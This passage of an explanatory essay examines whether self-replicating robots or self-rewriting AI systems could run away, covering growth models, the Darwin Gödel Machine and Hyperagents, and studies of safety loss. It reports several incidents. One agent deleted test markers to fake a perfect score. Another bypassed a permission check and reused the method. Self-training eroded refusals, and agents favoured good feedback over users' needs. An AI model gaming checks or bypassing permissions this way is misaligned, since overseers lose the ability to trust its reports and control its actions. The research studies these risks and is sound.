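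A mirror bacterium would have near-complete closure from the start. Like ordinary bacteria, it would build its own membranes, enzymes and copying machinery from simple nutrients, so it would need no factory to supply missing parts. Freitas gives a generation time of 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest ordinary bacteria, though a mirror version might grow more slowly. It would also pass on mutations from its first division, so it could adapt to the places where it survived.

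A mirror bacterium's reproduction number, R, is much harder to predict. Fewer natural enemies would raise R, but a shortage of suitable food could lower it, because many nutrients come in left- and right-handed forms. Some, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and a mirror bacterium that could photosynthesise would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals. R might therefore exceed 1 in some environments and not in others.

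Since the 2024 warning, much of the debate has been about which earlier stages of research to restrict. Scientists discussed this at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce by themselves, and Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued for treating research on them separately from the creation of mirror organisms.

### What today's robots lack

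The table compares today's robots with a mirror bacterium, if somebody made one.

| Requirement | Today's robots | What it would take | A mirror bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble a working copy | Only from finished modules | Better automated assembly | Yes |
| Make every essential part | No; factories supply chips, motors and batteries | A compact, automated industry, or much simpler parts | Yes, from simple nutrients |
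| Find energy and raw materials | No | Solar power, mining and refining without people | Yes, where suitable nutrients exist |
| Keep R above 1 without people | No; R is zero | All of the above, and copies that last long enough to reproduce | Possible, but uncertain |
| Pass on useful changes | Only when a computer and an arm or printer do the copying | Robots that carry and copy their own designs | Yes |

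No known law of physics prevents robots from meeting these requirements, so all of them are engineering problems. Storing a design in a robot and copying it into the next one is easy, but making the robot's chips from sand and metal ore currently takes a large industry and many suppliers. Evolving a better crawler brings a laboratory no closer to making chips from raw materials.

Even if engineers solved all these problems, a regional plague of machines would not be an existential risk, because humanity could recover. To threaten everyone, the machines would have to keep R above 1 across most of the world while people tried to destroy them. If R were 3 and a generation took a year, people would have to destroy more than two-thirds of each year's machines before those machines reproduced to make the population shrink. That would be a huge task, but large robots are visible and need open ground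 for solar panels or mines. Microscopic machines would be much harder to find.

The machines would also need enough material to keep multiplying. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that lived on a single, widespread material, such as tyre rubber or road asphalt. He estimated that the world's asphalt amounts to only about 0.6 per cent of the mass of living things. Machines that consumed it would wreck transport and could cause severe shortages, but they would stop multiplying when the asphalt ran out unless they could live on something else. Machines that ate living things would have to outpace regrowth, which Freitas put at 0.4 to 10 per cent of the world's biomass a year.

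Machines that could build themselves from ordinary rock and run on sunlight would face neither limit. Freitas calculated that such replicators, if microscopic, would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, even if they were perfectly spread over the world's land and turned 30 per cent of the available sunlight into useful power. By then they would have replaced roughly the top centimetre of the land surface. Multiplying on that scale could be an existential catastrophe, but the machines would have to make all their own parts from common minerals, which no existing robot comes close to doing.

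## When does self-modification become self-improvement that feeds on itself?

Unlike runaway multiplication, which requires parts that robots cannot yet make, runaway improvement may require no new parts, because a program can rewrite itself on the computer that already runs it. It does require a loop in which each gain helps the system make the next one.

A carpenter who makes a better saw can build the next chair faster, but the improvement feeds on itself only if the saw also helps to make better saws. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improving system in terms of its current state, an updater that proposes changes, and an evaluator that guides the choice among them. Improvement in such a system can feed on itself only if the system also changes the updater or the evaluator.

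In the Cambridge experiment, the state was the list of crawler genotypes, the updater was the program that mutated and recombined them, and the evaluator was the speed score. Ten generations of selection changed only the genotypes, so the program would have produced an eleventh generation by the same rules as the second.

### Good's argument and the condition behind it

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He presented it as a benefit as well as a threat, and the paper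 opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The argument assumes what the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls an extendible method: a way of creating intelligence that people or machines can easily improve to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since it is unclear how people could improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks artificial evolution probably is extendible, because once it had produced a human-level AI, people could improve the algorithm and run it for longer. But people would then be the ones improving the method, and the evolving population would not yet be improving it by itself.

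The feedback loop depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more capable than its designer, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as capable as the first designer. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total improvement approaches only about 21 per cent, however many machines are built.

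Intelligence is hard to define, so Chalmers also restates the argument without that concept. The restated argument needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, one that increases along with the ability to create systems that have more of it. Programming is a plausible candidate, because a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. Many capacities people care about, such as waging war or being happy, are probably not self-amplifying. They would grow explosively only if they increased along with a self-amplifying capacity.

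This kind of loop could start in a system less intelligent than humans. Chalmers allows that even a much less intelligent system could begin the process if it could improve itself, though he doubts that this is easy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also considers Good's starting point much higher than necessary. He guesses that a runaway would take much more than an improved evolutionary algorithm but significantly less than a high-speed team of artificial John von Neumanns, though he says this guess rests mostly on ignorance.

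### A simple model of the loop

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expresses the speed of the process as a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort and recalcitrance both double, the system improves no faster than before.

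In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) writes optimisation power as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is its own contribution and β is the contribution of outsiders, such as researchers. If recalcitrance stays constant and α is positive, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, growth settles at a steady rate and there is no explosion.

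Both cases fit a more general formula. Suppose that optimisation power is proportional to Iᵖ and recalcitrance to I^q. Then

dI/dt = k × Iᵃ, with a = p − q,

where dI/dt is the rate of improvement and k sets the overall pace. The exponent a shows how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Benthall's exponential case has a = 1 − 0 = 1, and his steady case has a = 1 − 1 = 0.

If ability starts at 1 and k is 1, the solution is I = eᵗ when a is 1, and

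I = [1 + (1 − a)t]^(1/(1 − a))

for other values of a. With a at 1.5, the formula gives infinite ability at t = 2. No real system can reach infinity, so something must slow the process down before then. Multiplying the rate of improvement by (1 − I/K) adds a ceiling K, because the extra factor falls towards zero as I approaches K. The table compares three exponents, with and without a ceiling of 100.

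| Exponent a | Ability at t = 1.5, no ceiling | Ability at t = 1.5, ceiling of 100 | Ability at t = 2, ceiling of 100 | Time to reach 90 under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 34.4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 13 | 73 | 2.1 |

A ceiling rules out infinite growth but may not remove the danger. All three systems end up near 100, but the fastest reaches 90 about sixteen times sooner than the slowest, which gives people much less time to react. If human researchers are at 1 on this scale, even the slowest system eventually far surpasses them. A ceiling of 1.2 would be much more reassuring, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limits set by physics.

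*Against the singularity hypothesis* defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The exponent bears on the acceleration. Whether there is a discontinuity also depends on the height of the ceiling, the pace k, and what the growing ability allows the system to do.

### Why nobody can read the exponent off a graph

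The exponent is disputed, and it is hard to estimate from early measurements. At t = 0.2, ability in the three cases is 1.21, 1.22 and 1.23. Any realistic measurement error would hide these differences, even though ability in one system is heading towards infinity and in another will take more than thirty units of time to approach a ceiling of 100.

The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that any measure for which the argument works can be replaced by another, such as its logarithm, for which it fails. Exponential growth in I is linear growth in log I. An exponent therefore means little unless people first agree on a scale that reflects what they care about, such as the number of research problems a system can solve in a month.

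An early argument for an extreme exponent shows how much the answer depends on what the model leaves out. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky supposed that computer speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once computers do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The full series adds up to four years, after which speed is infinite. This corresponds to an exponent of 2 in the formula above. But the argument assumes that chip design speeds up exactly as fast as the designers do, with no delay for building factories or testing chips. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

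### Why natural selection hardly improved its own search

Biological evolution is the longest-running improvement process known, and it eventually produced animals that design machines. Yet Yudkowsky argues that its search method stayed essentially constant throughout the evolution of mammals. It kept relying on random mutation, recombination and differences in reproduction.

Evolution is slow. Yudkowsky gives the standard formulas for a mutation that increases an individual's fitness by a fraction s in a population of N. The mutation has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000 therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading, which would take about 768 generations. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts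 in a day.

Natural selection produced *Homo erectus*, an early human with a much larger brain than its ancestors. The larger brain helped its owner survive and reproduce, which helped spread the genes for it. But *Homo erectus* did not use that brain to choose useful changes to its DNA, and mutations remained as random as before. Humans became able to design intelligent systems deliberately only much later, which is why Good's argument begins with machines that can do the same.

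Evolution has sometimes improved its own search. Yudkowsky mentions sex as a fundamental innovation of this kind. It lets a single offspring inherit useful mutations that arose in two different individuals. Without it, one of those mutations would have to happen again in the descendants of the individual that had the other. But such innovations are rare, partly because selection favours them only indirectly. A change that helps distant descendants adapt will disappear if the animals that carry it leave fewer offspring in the meantime.

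### Evolving the size of a mutation

Some evolutionary algorithms do change part of their own search. In evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s, each individual can carry a gene for the typical size of its own mutations. If x is a motor setting and σ is the mutation size, the program first changes σ and then uses the new value to change x:

σ′ = σ × e^(τz₁)
x′ = x + σ′ × z₂

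Here z₁ and z₂ are random numbers centred on zero, and τ is a constant that controls how quickly σ can change. Nobody scores σ directly, but individuals with a suitable σ tend to have better offspring, and those offspring inherit it.

Suppose the best angle for a motor is 60 degrees and a robot starts at 10. Mutations of about 10 degrees bring it close within a few generations. But once it reaches 59 degrees, most changes of that size move it further away, and changes of about half a degree do better. A population that evolves its mutation size can make this switch by itself, while one that keeps the original size would waste most of its later trials.

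This improves the program's ability to improve, but the benefit soon runs out. The gene is a single number, and once it suits the problem, the program cannot use it to invent a new kind of mutation or a better way to choose parents. In the growth model, a good mutation size raises k for a while without making each gain lead to a larger one. The gene can even help keep a population stuck on a local maximum. Almost every large mutation there makes an individual worse, so selection favours smaller ones, which make it harder to escape.

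### Evolving the ability to evolve

A population can also become better at producing useful mutations, an ability biologists call evolvability, by changing how its genes affect the body. For example, a four-legged robot may walk well only if its left and right legs are the same length. If separate genes control the two sides, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of the right mutation, both sides will lengthen together in only 1 in 10,000 offspring, compared with 1 in 100 if one gene controls both. A lineage that acquires the shared gene will produce good walkers much faster.

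Evolvability can build up over time, because one change to how genes work may make another useful. This makes it a better candidate for a lasting feedback loop than mutation size. But the advantage is usually specific to the kind of problem the lineage has faced. The shared gene helps with symmetrical walking but hinders the search if a later task needs one long leg and one short one. It also doesn't improve other parts of the search, such as how fast each test runs or how parents are chosen.

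A faster search, the usual sign of success in this area, does not by itself prove that runaway self-improvement is possible. Yudkowsky reports that some improved evolutionary algorithms find solutions hundreds of times faster than basic ones and can design useful radio antennas. But as of 2013 they were nowhere near able to evolve something as complex as a spider, and people had designed the improvements that made them faster.

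### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a much more complete loop in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its code, its hardware, the information it has about its environment, and the score it is meant to maximise. While one part of the program works on its task, another searches systematically for proofs.

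The machine changes its code only after proving that switching now will bring a higher expected score than keeping the old code and continuing to search. This comparison accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later. If the new code contains a faster proof search, the machine can use it to look for the next rewrite. Improvements can then help produce further improvements, which happens only to a limited extent in evolution strategies.

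The proof requirement limits which changes the machine can make, and may prevent it from changing at all. Proving that even a short program works correctly can be laborious, and a Gödel machine would have to prove that an entire new version of itself would do better in an uncertain world. Some improvements would have no proof within its axioms, for reasons related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the axioms include a false assumption about the environment, the machine could also "prove" that a change is an improvement when it makes things worse. Chalmers cites the Gödel machine as a theoretical example of self-improvement below the human level, but he noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented it and that the practical obstacles were large. Later designs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replace the proof with practical tests.

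### Why a faster crawler does not help to make the next one

The five-cube crawler has less of a feedback loop than any of these systems. Its speed affects which genotypes the program copies, but not how the program mutates them, how quickly the arm glues cubes together, or how accurately the camera measures movement. In Benthall's terms, α is zero and all the optimisation power comes from outside, in β. If β stays constant while improvements become harder to find, progress slows.

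A laboratory could create a partial loop by letting robots do some of the work of producing other robots. Suppose a robot arm takes nine minutes to build each crawler and one minute to test it. If evolution also improved the arm, and a better arm could build better arms, construction might keep getting faster. But even if construction were instant, each test would still take a minute, so the laboratory could run at most ten times as many trials a day. To speed up evolution further, it would have to shorten the tests, run many at once, or learn more from each.

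A self-improvement loop is more likely to form in the updater. Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models could both produce the variations in an evolutionary search and judge which results are worth exploring. A language model trained on some mechanics could propose better crawlers than random mutation does, but better crawlers would not by themselves improve the language model. Self-improvement would feed on itself only if the results were also used to make a better language model, or if the model could rewrite the search program and keep the versions that searched better.

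### Whether the gains would keep coming

Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, which corresponds to the reproduction number in a population of robots. He asks whether an AI that puts its ability into improving itself gets back less than it put in, slightly more, or much more.

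The argument for a return below 1 is that most problems have an enormous number of possible solutions, and searchers find the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky describes a version in which work w yields a gain of only log(w). An AI that invests 1,000 units of work then gains about 6.91 units. If it reinvests that gain, it puts in 1,006.91 units and again gains about 6.91, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster, is a milder case. It can compile itself, but doing so repeatedly does not produce an ever better compiler.

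Evidence from research and industry is mixed. Yudkowsky notes that Intel needed exponentially more researcher-hours and money for each new generation of chips, so ideas in that field were clearly getting harder to find. But computing power doubled more often than the investment did, so each extra unit of effort still brought a good return. Science as a whole looks less encouraging. The number of published papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that adding researchers lowers the average contribution, but acknowledges that later discoveries may simply be harder.

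Yudkowsky's main argument against diminishing returns comes from human evolution. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than the step from earlier, smaller-brained ancestors to *Homo erectus*. Instead, the fossil record shows brain size rising at a steady or slightly increasing pace. Yudkowsky infers that a process that also used its gains to make further improvements would accelerate. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers one lineage, brain size is a crude measure of ability, and selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time. It also does not establish that improvements remain easy to find beyond the human level.

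Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds the proportionality thesis plausible. He argues that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design, and gives Turing and the computer as an example. The example is weak, since Turing also had training, colleagues and earlier mathematics to build on. Chalmers's point about local maxima is stronger. Evolution has to improve designs in small steps, while a designer can recognise a promising idea that is quite different from the current design and go straight to it.

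Benthall gives a different argument against the loop, focusing on prediction, which a system would need for almost anything else. In Benthall's idealised model, a system could predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions, or collecting better data. Accuracy cannot go beyond perfect, and the hardware limits speed. The starting assumptions are by definition whatever the system did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way of revising them. Further improvement therefore depends on better hardware or data, both of which have to come from the outside world.

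This is a good argument that a program cannot reach unlimited ability by thinking alone, without more hardware or data, but a poor argument that the limits are close. Perfect accuracy on existing hardware is a ceiling like K in the growth model, and Benthall does not estimate how far below it today's systems, or human-level ones, are. Benthall also says that the argument is not decisive and that the difficulty of acquiring hardware and data depends on the environment. A program with money and an internet connection could rent more computers and buy data, but one confined to a laboratory machine could not.

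### Can software improve fast enough by itself?

Much of the current disagreement is about whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving only its software, while the supply of computer chips stays the same. Software changes take effect quickly, but new chip factories take years to build.

Yudkowsky's reactor illustrates why this delay matters. In the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. The immediate neutrons alone gave a factor of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If they had reached 1.0006 without the delayed ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, too quickly for anyone to push in a control rod. An AI that could sustain its own improvement through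 software alone would be like the faster reaction, while one that had to wait for chips, laboratory results or robot bodies would be more like the slower one. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration and does not claim that AI must behave the same way.

A short calculation shows what software alone would have to achieve. Let r be the number of times software ability doubles whenever the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research, and the amount it does each year is proportional to its ability, then the exponent in the growth model is

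a = 2 − 1/r.

If r is 1, a is also 1, and ability grows exponentially. If r is 2, a is 1.5, and each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, until ability reaches a ceiling. If r is two-thirds, a is 0.5, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. An explosion can therefore happen even as ideas become harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't grow faster than the AI researchers improve.

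The history of chess programs supports the claim that software can advance a long way without better hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Rybka 3 ran at about a fifth of the speed but had a rating about 500 points higher. This is good evidence that one kind of software had room to improve. But people made the improvements, using faster computers to test their ideas, so we can't infer what r would be for AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

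Experiments are the main obstacle to a software-only explosion. AI researchers learn whether an idea works by training and testing systems, which takes computing time. If every improvement needs both an idea and an experiment, having a thousand times as many ideas will mostly lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. The AI could get around this by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them on a smaller scale. How much this would help is an empirical question, and the formula for a leaves out the limit on experiments.

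In September 2026, Gong and colleagues wrote that many current systems can carry what they learn into later work without changing how they learn. They also warned against treating a higher test score as proof of a recursive loop. A coding agent that rewrites its own code and then solves more problems has improved, but researchers have to check whether the new version is also better at producing the next one to tell whether the improvement is recursive.

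People might also prevent an explosion by deciding not to build such systems, or the systems might be disinclined to create successors. Chalmers thinks obstacles of this kind are the most likely.

### Telling bounded evolution from dangerous self-improvement

A feedback loop can be harmless, since a compiler that somehow kept improving itself forever would still only compile programs. A system can also become more dangerous without a loop. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to finish a job, receives a high score, and saves the method as a reusable skill. The agent is no better at improving itself, but it will now break the rule more often, and a new model trained on its work may learn to do the same. The table therefore covers feedback along with five other questions that affect how much harm a system could do and whether people could stop it.

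| Test | Bounded evolution | Dangerous self-improvement | The five-cube crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change? | Designs within a fixed code | Also the code, the updater and the evaluator | The type, position and angle of each cube, and the motor settings |
| Do gains feed back? | No, or only until a setting such as mutation size is right | Yes, and each gain makes later gains larger or quicker | No |
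| How wide is the range of behaviour? | One task, or a few similar ones | Many tasks, including programming and getting round controls | Crawling |
| Who selects? | People, or a program with a score they control | The system, or a program with a score the system can alter | A computer, with the researchers' speed score |
| Who copies? | Equipment that people can switch off | The system itself, in places people do not control | A robot arm in the laboratory |
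| What resources can it reach? | Only what people supply | More computing power, money or materials, which it obtains for itself | The cubes, glue and electricity in the laboratory |

The crawler is on the safe side of every row, but many systems would be on the safe side of some rows and not others. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, so as it improved, so did its training partner, which is a form of feedback. But its range was narrow, and Hughes and colleagues point out that this kind of self-play cannot by itself discover new science or technology. The programs in Tierra copied themselves and nobody chose the survivors, but they could reach only the memory and processor time of a simulated computer.

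Adding a general-purpose computer and a radio to the crawler would change the rows on behaviour and resources. There would still be no feedback, because being good at commanding other machines would not improve the evolutionary program. That would change if the robot could command the desktop computer that held the program. A crawler that happened to alter the mutation rules or the speed score could then affect how every later generation evolved, and the researchers would no longer have sole control of selection.

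## How close do today's self-rewriting AI systems come?

Some software agents already edit the code that produces their successors, which the crawler could do only by accident. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run software. The system changes only the code that gives the model tools and controls how it uses them. The model itself, which supplies the ability to program, stays the same.

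### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system begins with an archive that holds a single simple agent. This agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random. A high test score raises an agent's chance, and having many working children lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
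2. The parent's language model reads the records of the parent's past tests and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent treats the proposal as an ordinary programming job and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

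The agent's code corresponds to the genotype in the Cambridge experiment, and the share of tasks it solves corresponds to the fitness function. But the Cambridge program mutated genotypes at random, while here the parent agent uses a language model to make deliberate changes. A child that programs better should therefore also be better at editing its own children.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of tasks. In SWE-bench, agents have to change existing software projects, often in several files at once. In Polyglot, they mostly have to write a solution from scratch in one of several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set.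 Such a gap is common when people use a noisy test to pick the best of many candidates, because the winner's score is usually partly due to luck.

The improvements were practical. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later agents could view particular lines and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. The final SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones.

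Most of these gains did not depend on the model the agents had evolved with. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original code. The gains transferred unevenly between the two sets of tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting score, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

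### Whether the gains fed back

Two comparison runs tested which parts of the system mattered, and the complete system beat both. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so improved agents never helped to make the next ones. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, there was no archive, and the system always edited the latest working version, so one bad change left a weaker agent to make the next change.

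The first comparison is the better evidence of a feedback loop, because it changed only which agent did the editing. It suggests that as agents got better at programming, they also got better at improving agents. It doesn't show that each gain made the next one larger or quicker, which runaway improvement would require. The score could have risen from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds even if the gains were shrinking all along, and a percentage score cannot show growth beyond 100.

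The archive helped because it kept lower-scoring agents whose descendants did better. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only its top scorer would have discarded them. Similarly, EQU evolved in Avida by way of a harmful mutation.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Language models sometimes generate false reports of running a test, and even fake its output. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did this less often. Their scoring code detected false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone.

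This is the same kind of failure as when the evolved program deleted the files of correct answers. That program found its loophole through random changes, but the coding agent had a language model that could read the code and the instructions, which makes loopholes easier to find. The change doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive anyone, since the search would have rewarded it whatever produced it. The researchers could trace what happened because the archive keeps every version of the code.

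### Which fixed parts have become changeable

The agents wrote their code in Python, a language that can express any program, so the genotype code put no limit on what might evolve. Zhang and colleagues imposed limits from outside by fixing the language model, the tasks, the rule for choosing parents and the number of rounds, and by running every agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with strict time limits. They left it to future work to let agents retrain the language model, which would have needed far more computing power.

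Later work has loosened several of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describes two successors. The survey presents Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent to keep changing its own tools while working on a task. The other, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with its descendants. It is therefore designed to reward the ability to evolve, which natural selection favours only indirectly.

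The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a less obvious fixed part, a human-written procedure that turned an agent's test results into an instruction for its next change. No agent could edit this procedure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that the system could still get better at improving itself only because its task was programming. If the task had been writing poetry, getting better at it would not have made an agent better at editing its own code.

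The researchers put both jobs in one editable program. A task agent does the task, and a meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. They tested the system on programming, reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for robots and grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. On Polyglot, a programming benchmark, the system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although the researchers had not tailored it to programming. On paper review and robot rewards, it did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems.

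The programs also changed how they made changes. Some added a lasting memory of earlier attempts, and some began tracking how well each version performed. To test whether these additions helped, the researchers used programs evolved on paper review and robotics to produce agents for grading mathematics, and the programs remained effective. When the researchers tested the two parts separately, nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which a rising test score alone could not have shown. But Zhang and colleagues say that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and that their main experiments kept the language models, tasks, scoring and choice of parents fixed.

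Evolutionary search has also slightly sped up the training of language models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that score well. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The models therefore helped to train their successors, but this feedback loop is weak. If every round cut the training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 rounds. People also chose which calculation to improve and when to train the next model.

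A model may even be able to edit its own parameters, the numbers that training sets. The Chinese news site Huxiu's November 2026 survey of the field, *递归自我改进*, reports that a method called Self-Rewriting let a model with 27 billion parameters do this. Its score on unfamiliar mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, with improvement over eight successive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves. Huxiu's account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the transfer tests in *Hyperagents*.

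Some systems also help set their own tasks and scores. Absolute-Zero is a single model that generates programming problems and learns by solving them. In the self-rewarding methods that Gong and colleagues review, the model learns partly from its own judgements.

| Part of the process | Cambridge crawlers | Darwin Gödel Machine | Later systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual design | Evolves, within a few cubes | Evolves, as any Python program | The same |
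| Method of proposing changes | Fixed | Partly evolves, because agents do the editing | Fully editable in *Hyperagents* |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed | Editable only in preliminary tests in *Hyperagents* |
| Language model | None | Fixed | Edited by the model itself in Self-Rewriting, according to Huxiu |
| Tasks and score | Fixed | Fixed | Partly set by the model in Absolute-Zero and self-rewarding methods |
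| Computing power | Fixed | Fixed | Still supplied by people; AlphaEvolve made some of it go further |

These changes come from separate projects, and combining them would not automatically produce runaway self-improvement. Wen (2026) surveys the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them. Wen finds no evidence yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

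The need to check changes may hold such systems back. Huxiu reports that verification made up 75 to 94 per cent of the costs in the study RSI Tax. If that range is typical, a system that generated new ideas at no cost could still run only 7 to 34 per cent more rounds on the same budget. The crawlers' tests limit their evolution in a similar way.

### What happens to safety over many rounds

A system can improve its score while losing something the score does not measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing agents' behaviour before and after they retrained their language model, stored memories, made or collected tools, or reorganised their workflow.

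Every model that trained on data it had generated itself became less safe. The researchers ran Absolute-Zero's training on two models for 200 steps and gave them a set of harmful requests after every ten steps. The share of requests that the models handled safely gradually fell during training. After its self-training, an agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites.

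A gradual decline matters because small losses add up. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of removing a particular safety rule, and nobody puts the rule back, the chance that it survives 20 rounds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, even though any single round would probably pass inspection.

In the memory experiment, the model itself never changed. A coding agent worked through SWE-bench tasks three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without access to those notes.

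| Response to requests for harmful code | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Neither | 0% | 25.0% |

The notes came from ordinary programming work, and nobody had tried to corrupt them. Part of the effect might come from the longer prompt, but an agent that keeps notes will have long prompts in normal use too.

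An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memories. Researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60 per cent of cases, several leading models chose what had earned good feedback over what the person needed. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to somebody who had been shot. The researchers designed the histories to contain a shortcut, so the result shows that agents can take one, but not how often they would encounter one in practice.

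The tool experiments gave even higher failure rates. Agents made or reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76 per cent of cases, and failed to spot and reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93 per cent of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones. The decline during self-training is more likely to persist in newer models, because it results from selecting for one thing and ignoring another.

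Gong and colleagues explain the loss of safety in terms that Lewontin would recognise. Proposed updates supply variation, the evaluator selects among them, and whatever the system stores carries the result into later versions. They describe six ways in which this can go wrong:

- Intent drift: the agent gradually puts high scores ahead of its instructions. A research agent might come to prefer publishable findings to findings that others can repeat.
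- Accumulated error: a mistake in an early summary becomes the basis for a skill, and the skill's apparent success makes the mistake look correct.
- Contaminated experience: false or one-sided information enters the memory. An agent may, for example, wrongly remember that it has permission to do something.
- Erosion of safety properties: updates weaken a rule that used to hold, such as protecting private data, while performance improves.
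- Distorted selection: the evaluator has a blind spot. If the system revises its evaluator using work that the same evaluator approved, the blind spot may grow.
- Inheritance: an unsafe tendency passes to other systems. Experiments have found that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that does not visibly contain it.

Gong and colleagues classify these dangers but don't measure them. They note that many of the studies they cite found a problem at one moment and didn't follow it through repeated updates. They also warn that the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove inheritance, since all of them may have picked it up from the same source. Shao and colleagues' repeated measurements during training are therefore particularly useful, although they cover a short period, only 200 steps of a small model's training.

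### How much AI speeds up AI research

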